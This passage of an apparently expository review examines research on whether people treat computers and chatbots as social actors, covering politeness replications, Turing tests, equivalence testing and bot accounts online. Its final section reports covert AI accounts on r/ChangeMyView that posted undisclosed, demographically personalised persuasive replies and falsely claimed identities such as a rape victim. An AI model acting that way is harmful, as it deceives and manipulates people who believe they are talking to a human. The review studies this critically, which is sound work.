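Both of Heyselaar's groups rated the tutor as highly as the polite group had in the original experiment. Heyselaar suggests that, because people now tend to assume that computers share information through the cloud, participants in the next room may have thought the tutoring computer would have access to their answers, and been polite as well. A group answering on paper could have tested this, because few people would expect the computer to have access to those answers. Alternatively, Dutch students in 2022 may have liked the tutor more than the Stanford students did.

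Researchers at the University of Würzburg had already tried a smartphone version in 2018, with 108 participants. A phone taught them 20 facts about Canada, tested them and praised its own help. They then rated its teaching on four adjectives using a ten-point scale, a third of them on the same phone, a third on another phone from the laboratory, and a third on their own.

Heyselaar counts this experiment among the successful replications, which is generous. Ratings did not differ significantly between people who answered on the teaching phone and those who answered on another laboratory phone (p = .82), the comparison closest to the original. Ratings were significantly lower only when people answered on their own phones, and these low ratings came mostly from the 17 people who felt close to their phones. They gave the teaching phone an average of 5.60, compared with 7.42 from the 19 who felt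 less close to theirs and 7.86 from people who answered on the teaching phone.

The Würzburg researchers suggested that people might favour their own phone as they favour members of their own group. That would be a social response, but a different one from being polite to the teaching phone. Alternatively, people attached to their own phones may have judged the unfamiliar one less favourably by comparison, as they might judge an unfamiliar car against their own.

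FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a conceptual replication by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020), which tested the same idea with robots. Their data did not support their hypotheses, and they described the effect as less robust than earlier work had suggested. If more social cues produce stronger responses, a robot should have been more likely to elicit politeness than a computer that displays text.

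### Does the effect wear off?

Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers would have been new to them. Today's students have grown up with such programs. The effect should fade as people get used to one kind of machine and appear with newer kinds, such as chatbots and robots.

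This defence preserves the social-rules claim for chatbots but gives up an important part of the original theory. Reeves and Nass held that the response came from brains that evolved when only humans behaved socially, and that it was "true for every group we have tested", including technology experts. Thirty years is far too short for evolution to have changed that response. If familiarity removed the effect, people must have learned to respond differently, which would fit Gambino and colleagues' theory of scripts for media agents.

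To support the argument, Heyselaar lists cases in which people responded socially to technology that was new at the time: a talking navigation system in 2005, a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Heyselaar contrasts these with studies that failed to find social responses to older technology, including a text-based chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021. But this sorting depends heavily on judgement. Robots appear in both lists, and few people had become used to them by 2021. The Würzburg researchers mention another awkward case, a 2002 experiment that also failed to find politeness towards personal digital assistants, although the devices were fairly new.

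Heyselaar also cites studies in which interest faded. Children learned more from a robot tutor at first, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. Adults who talked to a chatbot over three weeks rated it less likeable and less intimate each time. These studies show that enthusiasm wears off, but people can lose enthusiasm for a colleague and still be polite to them.

The best evidence that familiarity weakens the effect comes from a comparison of age groups. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a later preprint, found the effect among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, but not among adults aged 18 to 29. It attributes the difference to younger people being familiar with social cues from computers and therefore less sensitive to them.

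However, the older adults have had much longer to get used to computers, so they should have lost the effect first if total experience mattered. The familiarity argument can explain the finding only if habits form early, so that people who met sociable machines as children learned to discount their cues, while people who met them as adults kept applying human rules. This is plausible, but it is a different hypothesis from a novelty effect that wears off within weeks.

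Age itself may also matter. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites research in which older adults perceived voice technology as more humanlike than younger adults did. It also describes a theory that people attend more to positive emotion and emotionally meaningful goals as they grow older. If this theory explains the difference, today's young adults will become more responsive to machines as they age, whereas the familiarity argument implies they will not.

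*Being a nice partner* found a similar age pattern with conversational agents, programs that talk with their users. Older adults rated the agent as more pleasant when the agent itself asked for the rating than when a human experimenter did, while younger adults gave similar ratings to both. The human was an interviewer, not a partner to be compared with the agent, so the result again concerns only the social-rules claim.

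Older adults can apply social rules to computers and still respond to them differently than to humans. In *Agency beliefs, interaction, and performance when learning with computers*, older adults worked with a partner to agree on names for abstract shapes. Those who believed the partner was a computer took longer, made more errors and later remembered the names in less detail than those who believed it was human.

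To test the familiarity argument properly, researchers could recruit heavy users and near-novices in each age group and have everyone do the politeness experiment with both a desktop tutor and a chatbot. If familiarity is the cause, heavy users should show a smaller effect than near-novices of the same age. If ageing is the cause, older people should show a larger effect whatever their experience.

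An even better test would randomly assign novices to use an unchanged chatbot for several months or not at all, then check whether practice had made them less polite to it. It would need many more than ten people per group, because a reduction in an already small effect is hard to detect.

### Chatbots built on language models

*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* applies the defence to modern chatbots. It accepts that Heyselaar found no effect for desktop computers, but expects CASA to hold for chatbots because they are still emerging and their social cues are more advanced. These two reasons lead to different predictions. If novelty produces the response, the response should fade as people use chatbots more, but if the quality of the cues produces it, the response should persist and may even grow as chatbots improve.

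Research from 2025 and 2026 is related to the politeness experiment but does not repeat it. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) repeated a 2019 study of chatbots that speak for a brand. A more conversational style again gave people a stronger sense of social presence, which improved their attitude to the brand, but the effects were generally smaller than in 2019. The style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent the chatbot seemed. The familiarity argument predicts smaller effects, but replications often find smaller effects than the original studies for statistical reasons alone. Both studies compared one chatbot style with another and, like the Stanford experiments, did not include a human partner for comparison.

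People seem less polite to AI in everyday use than the laboratory results would suggest. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 conversations with AI as blunt (terse requests with no softening words) in 81.5%, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. There was no matching sample of messages to people, and colleagues who work together closely can also be terse. Leaving out "please" is also different from giving an honest rating to a partner that has just praised itself, so these figures do not contradict the politeness experiment.

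Comparisons with human conversation are more informative, and *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites two. Lazebnik and colleagues (2025) found that politeness declines faster over a conversation with AI than over one between people. Lumer and Buschmeier (2023) found that people soften their requests to human partners but address AI more directly. These findings count against the equal-strength claim for polite language.

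UC Santa Cruz's *Ph.D. candidate Elise Duffau co-authors article on voice assistant politeness* reports that how polite people judged a phrase to be depended on the activity and on whether they believed they were communicating with a person or an artificial agent. This is evidence against the belief-independence claim, at least for judgements of politeness.

A chatbot version of the original experiment would also have to settle what counts as a different partner. In the 1990s, a second computer was plainly a separate machine. Today a user may open the same chatbot on two laptops and think of it as one partner, or start a new conversation on the same laptop and think of it as two. An experimenter could have the chatbot tutor ask one group to rate its teaching, and have another company's chatbot or a human interviewer ask the other groups. Repeating these conditions with a human tutor would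 show whether people are as polite to the chatbot as they are to a person.

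## How to test whether two responses are equivalent

Adding a human tutor would give the politeness experiment the comparison it lacks. But a human tutor would write different messages from a chatbot, so a difference in politeness could come from the messages or from what students believe about the tutor. Experimenters need a design that separates these two causes and a check on what participants believed. They also need a statistical test that can show two responses are close, which the usual test cannot.

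### Four designs

Suppose people chat with a partner and then rate its warmth from one to ten. Suppose also that the average rating depends on both who wrote the messages and which label people saw.

| | Label: "human" | Label: "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the messages | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| A chatbot wrote the messages | 6.6 | 6.0 |

The simplest experiment compares a real person with a real chatbot, both honestly labelled. Both average 6.0 here because the chatbot wrote warmer messages, but its label cancelled the advantage. An experimenter who ran only these two groups might wrongly conclude that people respond to chatbots as they do to humans. This comparison may be enough for a company that wants to replace its staff with a chatbot, but it cannot test the belief-independence claim because the source and the label change together.

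Leaving out the labels does not solve the problem. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either a live human or OpenAI's GPT-4 without telling them which, then asked them to guess. Their guesses depended partly on how the opponent wrote.

The second design is the Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person writes under both labels. It compares the two ratings in the top row of the table, where the "chatbot" label lowers the rating by a full point. The partner converses as well as a person does, but a writer who knows which label the participant sees may write more stiffly as a "chatbot". Appel and colleagues limited this risk by having the experimenter trigger preset questions.

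In the third design, one chatbot appears under two labels, as in the bottom row, where the "chatbot" label lowers the score by 0.6 points. Researchers can easily withhold the label from the program, but the messages in a live conversation will still differ because the chatbot responds to what people write. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) presented the same chatbot either as an AI or as an "expert". People who thought they were writing to an AI used four or five fewer different words on average. A chatbot that receives plainer messages may give plainer answers. The label is still the original cause of any difference between the groups, but part of its effect may come through the replies. Lew and Walther avoided this by showing people a finished chat, but this meant that participants had no conversation of their own.

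The fourth design tests all four combinations of writer and label, as the 2026 study of interpersonal closeness did. It can measure the effect of the writer, the effect of the label, and whether the label matters more for one writer than for the other. In the table, the "chatbot" label lowers the score by 1.0 points when a person writes and by 0.6 when a chatbot does. Such an experiment has to be large, because measuring the difference between these two drops as precisely as their average takes four times as many participants.

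### What participants believe about the partner

Using an unlabelled chatbot as the "human" condition would spare an experimenter from lying to participants, but it would not work, because participants may still recognise it as AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether an AI label makes a persuasive chatbot less convincing. Afterwards, 98–99% of participants in every group, including those who had seen no label, said that they had talked with an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the chatbot's polished, information-rich style gave it away. They were testing disclosure and did not present the unlabelled chatbot as human. Similar responses in these groups would not support the belief-independence claim, because nearly all participants believed they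 had talked with an AI.

In the donation experiment, 34.3% of people who saw the name "Jessie" thought their partner was human, compared with 36.1% of those who saw "Jessie [bot]". The tag was supposed to lower that share, but the share was slightly higher with it. So even if believing the partner was human had a huge effect on donations, the two groups would have given about the same amount.

Labels that suggest a human also work imperfectly. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 45% of the people who had talked to the "expert" later described it in words that showed they thought it was human. Another 21% suspected an AI, and 34% wrote too little to tell. People may not recognize even a real human partner. Salvi and colleagues found that people who had debated a human correctly identified their opponent as human only 52% of the time, no better than chance.

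These doubts shrink any difference between the groups. Suppose that believing a partner is human raises people's agreement by 10 points, and that a "human" label persuades 45 in every 100 people who would otherwise have thought they were talking to a bot. The two groups will differ by only 4.5 points. Without a belief check, researchers can't tell whether a small difference means belief matters little or the label convinced few people.

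How often people recognise a language model depends on how it writes. The best evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Each participant chatted with a human and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the human. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the human in 73% of games when it was instructed to write like an introverted young person who used slang, and in 36% without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, in 23% of games, partly because some thought an AI would not be so rude.

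Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They set no time limit, and participants mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human in only one of 37 games. The researchers suggest that short time limits explain the earlier successes. However, when Jones and Bergen extended their games to 15 minutes, participants still chose GPT-5, with the slang-using persona, as the human in 59% of games, and people who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo is also older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, so the time limit is probably not the main reason for the difference.

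Other tests gave results between these. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) cites an online game in which more than 1.5 million players identified bots correctly 60% of the time after two-minute chats. In the paper's own small experiment, 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups of four, and the people sometimes took models for humans. Longer texts do not reliably make the distinction easier. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers tried to tell real group discussions from model-written ones and did best at an intermediate length.

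These figures do not apply directly to studies of donations or friendship. Players of a Turing test know that one partner may be a machine and look for signs of it, while someone chatting about a charity may never consider the question. It also seems hard to predict who will be fooled, since Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made people consistently more accurate. Researchers therefore need to check, in each experiment, what participants believed about their partner.

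A confidence scale is more informative than a forced choice between "human" and "bot", which records a guess as if it were a belief. Asking participants what they think their partner is before the main measurement may make them suspicious. It is usually better to ask afterwards, because the question then can't affect the main result, although the answers may depend on how the conversation went.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

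An ordinary significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. If they would not be very surprising, the difference is not significant. But the same data may also be compatible with a large difference, especially when few people took part, so an experimenter who wants to find "no significant difference" can usually do so by recruiting very few people.

The Turing test results include an example. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if participants do not choose it significantly less often than half the time. Paid online participants chose GPT-4.5 without its persona in 32 of 76 games, or 42%, which was not significantly below half. At the same rate, it would have failed after about 110 games. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that passing requires "confirming a null result", and they included ELIZA to show that their participants could spot a poor imitation.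 This shows that the test could detect a large gap, but not that it could detect a modest one. (The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona does not have this problem, because 73% is significantly above half.)

Salvi and colleagues write that GPT-4 performed "similarly to humans" in the debates when it had no personal information about its opponent. They estimated that people's odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 22% higher after debating GPT-4 than after debating a human, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% lower to 77% higher. That interval covers the values reasonably compatible with the data, so GPT-4 may have been somewhat less persuasive than a human, equally persuasive or much more persuasive.

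The same paper shows that a significant result and a non-significant result do not necessarily differ from each other. GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than humans when it had personal information about its opponent, but not when it had none. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 was not significant (p = .07). The data therefore do not establish either that the versions differ or that they are equivalent.

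### Two one-sided tests

No statistical test can show that a difference is exactly zero. It can show that the difference is smaller than some amount that people care about. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, called two one-sided tests:

1. Before collecting data, choose the smallest difference that would matter, and set one limit that far above zero and another that far below.
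2. Test whether the data rule out a difference at or above the upper limit.
3. Test whether the data rule out a difference at or below the lower limit.
4. Conclude that the responses are equivalent only if both tests succeed.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used this method to compare opinion change with and without the AI label. On a 100-point scale, they estimated a difference of 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, which is within the limits they had set of plus and minus 3.7 points.

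The first step in checking their result is to find the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so the standard error is:

(2.08 + 1.97) ÷ (2 × 1.645) = 1.23 points

The upper limit is the nearer one. Its distance from the estimate, in standard errors, is:

(3.7 − 0.06) ÷ 1.23 = 2.96

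If the true difference were 3.7 points, an estimate at least this far below it would occur about 0.15% of the time, which rounds to the published p value of .002. The lower limit is slightly further from the estimate, at 3.06 standard errors. Both tests therefore succeed, and researchers report the larger of the two p values.

Readers can get the same answer from a 90% confidence interval without calculating the two tests. If the whole interval lies between the equivalence limits, both tests succeed. The interval covers 90% because each test allows a 5% chance of error on its own side, so 5% is left out at each end.

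The conclusion depends on the limits. With limits of plus and minus two points, the same data would have failed the test, because the interval reaches 2.08. Researchers who choose limits after seeing the data can always make them wide enough to show equivalence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr registered theirs in advance, at 0.15 standard deviations, or 3.7 points based on a pilot study. That difference is small by the usual conventions, but the chatbot moved opinions by only 12.6 points without a label. A label could therefore have removed more than a quarter of the chatbot's influence and the effect would still have been within the limits, but the interval makes a reduction of more than about two points unlikely.

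Ideally, the limits are based on a difference that people notice or care about. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Patients with back pain rate it on a 100-millimetre line, and they say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" once their rating has fallen by about 9 millimetres. If two treatments differ by less than that, patients would not notice the difference. Research on chatbots has few such benchmarks. For donations, a charity could set the limit by working out how much income it would have to lose before it preferred human fundraisers despite their cost.

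A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. If the interval for the label had run from 0.5 to 1.5 points, it would have excluded zero but still been well inside the limits.

Small studies, by contrast, usually cannot establish either a difference or equivalence. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that Ho and colleagues studied 98 people and concluded that those who confided in a supposed chatbot "experienced as many" benefits as those who confided in a supposed human. Shi and colleagues later cited the study to support their hypothesis that chatbot and human identities have equivalent effects.

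If the 98 people were split evenly and the two groups had exactly the same average, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of 1/49 + 1/49, or about 0.20 standard deviations. The 90% interval would run from about −0.33 to +0.33. On Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's scale, that is about eight points either way, more than twice their limit. If the question concerned only half of the participants, such as those who talked about their feelings, the interval would widen to about ±0.47, which is nearly as large as the human's advantage in social attraction in Lew and Walther's experiment. So even identical averages would not rule out a difference that most researchers would consider important.

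An experiment needs roughly 960 people per group to have a 90% chance of showing equivalence within 0.15 standard deviations, even if the true difference is zero. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had almost the same chance with about 500 per group because they had also asked for people's opinions before the conversation, which let them remove much of the variation unrelated to the label.

Some researchers instead use a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. Boissin and colleagues report a factor of about 518,000 in favour of a model in which neither the label nor the chatbot's tone had any effect. The factor is so large partly because the rival model added six effects, including the label, the tone and their combinations with each other and with the type of belief. If each had contributed equally, the factor for any one of them would have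 been about nine. A Bayes factor also does not measure how large a difference could be and still fit the data, so researchers still need an interval.

### Comparing people by what they came to believe

When many participants doubt the label, comparing those who thought the partner was human with those who thought it was a bot undoes the randomisation, because whatever leads people to a belief may also change how they respond. Dropping everyone who doubted the label has the same problem.

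Imagine 400 people chat with the same fundraising bot. Half see the label "human" and half see "bot". In each group, 100 people happen to have a smooth conversation and give $1.20 on average, while the other 100 have a clumsy one and give $0.60 on average. Neither the label nor people's beliefs have any effect on what they give.

The smoothness of the conversation does affect what people believe. Among those who see "human", 70 of the 100 with a smooth conversation believe that their partner is human, but only 20 of the 100 with a clumsy one do. Among those who see "bot", the numbers are 40 and 5. The experimenter can now compare the average donations in three ways:

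| Comparison | "Human" | "Bot" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by label | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.00 |
| Everyone, by belief | $1.09 | $0.80 | $0.29 |
| Only people who believed their label, by label | $1.07 | $0.83 | $0.24 |

Only the first comparison is right. In the other two, most people on the "human" side had smooth conversations, so their larger donations look like an effect of belief. Dropping the doubters makes it a comparison by belief even though the groups are still defined by label, because everyone left on one side believes that the partner is human and everyone left on the other believes that it is a bot.

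Something similar probably happened in the donation experiment. The chatbot's software classified only about 84% of users' messages correctly in testing, so some people must have had worse conversations than others. One participant decided that Jessie was a bot because it ignored an answer and "kept asking repeatedly". Shi and colleagues analysed the results by belief, then repeated the analysis on a "reduced dataset" of people who had believed the label, which included about a third of those who saw "Jessie" and nearly two-thirds of those who saw "Jessie [bot]".

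The change reversed one of the results. Among all participants, those who saw the "[bot]" tag rated the conversation as slightly more natural. In the reduced dataset, they rated it as significantly less natural. Shi and colleagues thought the reduced dataset gave a clearer picture, but we would expect the same reversal if an unnatural conversation made people conclude that they were talking to a bot.

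The same problem is easier to see in a study without random assignment. In *An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust*, Elson, Derrick and Merino (2021) told all 48 participants that a chatbot was a human survival expert, then compared those who believed it with those who did not. The believers reported more trust. But the study also found that people took expert knowledge as a sign of a human, and knowledge is a good reason to trust an adviser, human or not.

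The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In the debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its view than those who thought it was human. Salvi and colleagues warned that this was only a correlation. People may find it easier to concede to a machine, or they may have decided that an opponent who argued so well must be one, whereas in a friendly chat an impressive performance may suggest a human.

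Adjusting for the quality of the conversation does not reliably fix this. People usually rate quality after forming a belief, so the belief may have influenced the rating. There may also be other causes that nobody measured. Boissin and colleagues tried excluding participants who had detected the AI and found the same result, but they noted that such analyses cannot support firm causal conclusions.

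Excluding a few doubters, as Shechtman and Horowitz did, could bias the results much less than excluding half of the sample. Exclusions made before random assignment, such as those from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's attention checks, don't bias the comparison. Dropout can also bias it if it differs between labels. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 47.5% of people assigned to the "expert" label left before the end, compared with 42.7% of those assigned to the AI label. They therefore repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and still found no significant effect of the label.

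Experimenters can use belief checks without giving up randomisation. They compare everyone by the label they were given, then divide the difference in average responses by the difference in the share of people who believed their partner was human. In the invented example, 45% of the "human" group and 22.5% of the "bot" group believed this, and average donations were the same. The estimate is therefore zero divided by 0.225, which is zero and matches the true effect of belief. The method assumes that the label affects donations only by changing beliefs, and that it doesn't push anyone towards the opposite belief. The label also has to change many people's beliefs. In the donation experiment, the shares differed by 1.8 percentage points, and dividing by 0.018 would multiply any chance difference in donations more than fiftyfold.

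## Experiments and field studies with bot accounts on social media

On a social network, researchers can easily assign labels at random, showing the same posts under the name of a person or a program. Some have shown people pages labeled this way and asked what they thought of the account. Others have put bots into live discussions, with or without identifying them as bots.

### Reading a bot's posts

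Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2014), in *Is that a bot running the social media feed?*, compared how people perceive a bot and a human on Twitter (now X). They measured how credible and competent at communicating each seemed, and whether people intended to interact with it. They also measured social attraction (seeing the bot or human as a possible friend) and task attraction (wanting to work with the bot or human).

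Edwards and colleagues found no difference between the bot and the human in credibility, communication competence or people's intention to interact with them. People rated the human higher on both kinds of attraction. Edwards and colleagues interpreted the results in light of CASA. The results support the social-rules claim, since people were willing to call a program credible and competent. They count against the equal-strength claim for attraction but do not settle it for the other measures, because finding no difference does not establish equivalence.

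Later papers tend to cite the experiment for the similarities and leave out the difference in attraction. The mistake is easy to make because the original paper's abstract lists "attractive" among the qualities people saw in the bot before reporting that they found the human more attractive.

Spence, Edwards and colleagues (2019), in *'The bot predicted rain, grab an umbrella'*, compared a weather bot with a professional meteorologist and an amateur, all delivering the same messages. Most ratings were again similar, but people found the bot less socially attractive than the professional and more task attractive than the amateur. The experiment would have shown only a human advantage if it had left out the amateur, and only a bot advantage if it had left out the professional. So the answer to whether people respond to a bot as they would to a human depends partly on which human the researchers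 choose.

Spence and colleagues attributed these differences to mental shortcuts triggered by cues about the source. Sundar's machine heuristic would explain why a bot seems a better forecasting partner than an amateur, because forecasting is largely calculation. But it also implies that people should find the bot more credible than the amateur, and they did not.

The gap in social attraction is the more reliable of the two results. Comparing a bot with two humans on five measures requires ten comparisons. If these are independent and uncorrected, the usual 5% threshold gives a 40% chance of at least one false difference. The human's advantage in social attraction also appeared in 2014, and Lew and Walther later found it with a customer service chatbot. But task attraction favoured the human in 2014 and the bot over the amateur in 2019.

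A third study, *Differences in perceptions of communication quality between a Twitterbot and human agent* (Edwards, Beattie and colleagues, 2016), examined how much people thought about the information, whether they looked for more, and what they learned. Participants learned the same from the bot as from the human, which the researchers interpreted as consistent with CASA. This is weak evidence for the theory, because people can learn a fact from a poster without treating it as a social actor. We would therefore expect similar learning even if the bot produced no social response.

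An account page, like the finished chat that Lew and Walther showed their viewers, keeps the messages the same under every label but removes most of what makes a conversation social. Nobody addresses the reader, asks a question or waits for an answer. A page has language and perhaps a role, but it lacks interactivity, the third cue that Nass and Moon thought would trigger human scripts. Readers who feel no obligation to a human stranger whose posts they read will feel none to a bot either, so their responses to the two will match for a reason that does not apply to conversation.

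Ratings of a page also reflect how people expect to behave. Someone who says they would interact with a bot has not yet had to decide whether to answer its question or apologise for disagreeing with it.

### A labelled bot in a group discussion

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) put a bot into live conversations and varied its label. Groups of four or five people in the UK spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether health care should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from 66 experts' answers. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the discussion with the list and picked an argument that nobody had raised. The bot, which the researchers called ArgumentBot and participants knew as Alex, posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", followed by a short explanation.

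In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, the bot appeared as "Alex" or "Alex (Moderator)". The second, with 2,611 people, added "Alex (AI Participant)" and "Alex (AI Moderator)". The table gives the bot's effects in the second experiment, in standard deviations relative to groups without a bot.

| Label | Different arguments each person made | New arguments people said they saw | How representative the discussion seemed |
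|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | −0.01 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.15 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.19 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | 0.15 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The main measure was the number of different arguments each person made. This number did not differ significantly between the groups that saw an AI label and those that did not, and Vuk and colleagues concluded that disclosure had not weakened the bot's effect.

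The data support the more cautious conclusion that the AI label may have made no difference or may have removed as much as three-quarters of Alex's influence as a moderator. Alex's effect in that role was 0.23 without the label and 0.15 with it, so the best estimate is that the label removed about a third of the effect. The published comparisons with the groups that had no bot imply a standard error of about 0.06. If the difference between the labelled and unlabelled effects has a similar standard error, its 90% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.18 to +0.02.

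Comparing the labelled and unlabelled participants is even less informative about disclosure. As an ordinary participant, Alex had no detectable effect on this measure with or without the AI label, so there was no detectable influence for the label to reduce. The unlabelled participant raised the number of arguments by 0.16 in the first experiment, but that result did not replicate.

The bot's role seems to have mattered more than whether it carried an AI label. The moderator had a significantly larger effect than the participant when neither was labelled as AI, but the difference was smaller and not significant when they were. People may have given less weight to the authority of an AI moderator, although the evidence that the label changed the effect of the role is weak. The moderators' messages also appeared in orange, so their larger effect may have come from the colour and not the role.

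People's beliefs about whether Alex was a bot may have differed much less than the identities displayed in this experiment. No label said that Alex was human. In the conversations that Vuk and colleagues print, the other members mostly have surnames such as Hubbard and Morales, and Alex introduces each argument with the same formula. Many people will also have met automated moderators elsewhere. The researchers compared groups by label, so we can't tell from their results how many people took the unlabelled Alex for a person. Most may have recognised it as a bot, as nearly everyone did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

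The topic may also have affected how people interpreted the label. Alex sometimes argued that AI would make health care more reliable, and an AI label could make that argument seem biased. The results therefore might not apply to topics such as school uniforms, where the label would not raise this suspicion. Vuk and colleagues also acknowledged that the results might not apply to other topics, but because they thought people might be more open to new arguments about AI in health care than about questions on which they had already taken sides.

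### Chatbots for people who post toxic comments

The researchers in the discussion experiments paid their participants. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) approached people who had not volunteered for a study and offered them no payment. They worked with seven forums, called subreddits, on the discussion site Reddit. When moderators removed a comment that a classifier also labelled toxic, the researchers invited its author to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. About 12% of the people they invited agreed.

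The researchers assigned each of the 893 people who consented to either a conversation with a chatbot or a control group that received no further messages. In the first of two waves, the chatbot asked people why they had written the removed comment, and some versions told stories or cited the subreddit's rules. Many people found these chatbots condescending. In the second wave, the chatbots were more casual and began by asking about productive conversations or about something people were not proud of having done online.

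Many participants treated the chatbot as someone worth talking to. They thanked it, asked it for advice, and in a few cases confided in it about loneliness or their upbringing. Others insulted it, tried to make it misbehave, or objected to a bot telling them what to do. From the first wave to the second, the share of conversations with some self-reflection rose from 12% to 34%, and the share with hostility fell from 29% to 11%. The chatbot's new style may have caused the improvement, but the invitation had changed too. While 20% of people accepted the first invitation, which was about their removed comment, only 9% accepted the broader second one, so the second wave may have included a larger share of people with less to be angry about.

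In the four weeks after moderators removed the comment, people who had talked to a chatbot did not differ significantly from the control group in how toxic their comments were, how often moderators removed them, or how much they posted. Foote and colleagues suggest that participants may have expressed a wish to change in order to look good to the researchers or to the chatbot. If they were trying to impress the chatbot, they were following a human social rule, much like the Stanford students who praised the tutor directly. But they may also have meant what they said and failed to follow through, or have posted toxic comments too rarely to improve much.

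The invitation told everyone that they would be talking to a chatbot, so the experiment did not vary what people believed about their partner. It supports the social-rules claim, since people were polite, defensive or confiding with a partner they knew to be a program, but it does not show whether they would have behaved differently with a human. Foote and colleagues suggest that these users may be more open with chatbots than with people, partly because those who tried to provoke the chatbot soon got bored. To test this, they would need a group that talked to human moderators, or at least believed it was.

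### The covert accounts on r/ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post comments on r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit with almost four million members, without telling anyone there that a program had written them. People on the subreddit post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award it a "delta".

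A draft summary of the results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. For each suitable post, language models wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher also checked each comment for harmful content. The team randomly assigned posts to three kinds of reply:

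- Generic replies used only the text of the post.
- Personalised replies also used the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the author's earlier posts and comments.
- Community-aligned replies came from a model that the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

Personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8% and community-aligned replies 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for direct replies by human users. Among individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, about 99% had a lower rate than the personalised replies, as did 98% of those who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

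These figures come from 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on. The researchers excluded the rest because those posts had later been deleted. People who delete a post may be less likely to have awarded a delta, so excluding deleted posts could have inflated the rates. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, and deletions were equally common in all three groups, the rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%. They would still be above the human rate, which might also fall if the researchers counted deleted posts in the same way.

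The comparison with humans was not randomised, because human users chose which posts to answer. Many of their replies were probably hasty, whereas each AI reply was selected from 16 candidates. The comparison with experienced users is fairer, but their messages still differed from the AI's, so the AI may have done better only because it wrote better arguments.

The randomised comparison between kinds of reply is better evidence, and it does not suggest that sounding more like a community member helped. Replies that imitated the forum's successful comments earned about half as many deltas as generic ones. However, a single specially trained model wrote the imitations, while a mixture of three models wrote the other replies, so the difference may have nothing to do with style.

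The draft reports that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This suggests that most people believed they were arguing with a human, but some users may have suspected a bot and kept quiet because of one of the forum's rules. When the moderators announced the experiment in CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), they assured users that they could discuss fake AI accounts there without breaking that rule. Reddit's administrators had also removed some of the accounts for breaking the site's terms before the announcement.

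The researchers did not vary or measure whether people suspected that the replies came from an AI. The study shows how people respond to an AI that they have not been told about and mostly do not seem to have recognised. To find out whether the AI's identity mattered, the researchers would have needed to post some of the same replies from accounts labelled as AI.

It is particularly unsafe to assume that a label would have changed nothing, because the bots made claims about themselves. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments that the accounts had posted and the moderators had released with Reddit's permission. The bots claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 43% of the comments, appealed to personal experience in 65%, and appealed to outside sources such as laws or research in 75%. According to the CMV Mod Team, the accounts had posed as a rape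 victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

A bot label would affect these kinds of argument differently. Readers can check a statistic no matter who posts it, but a story about surviving abuse is evidence only if somebody survived it, so readers who learn that a program made it up have good reason to disregard it. They have that reason even if they apply social rules to machines and are as polite and friendly to the bot as to a person.

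### Objections to the experiment

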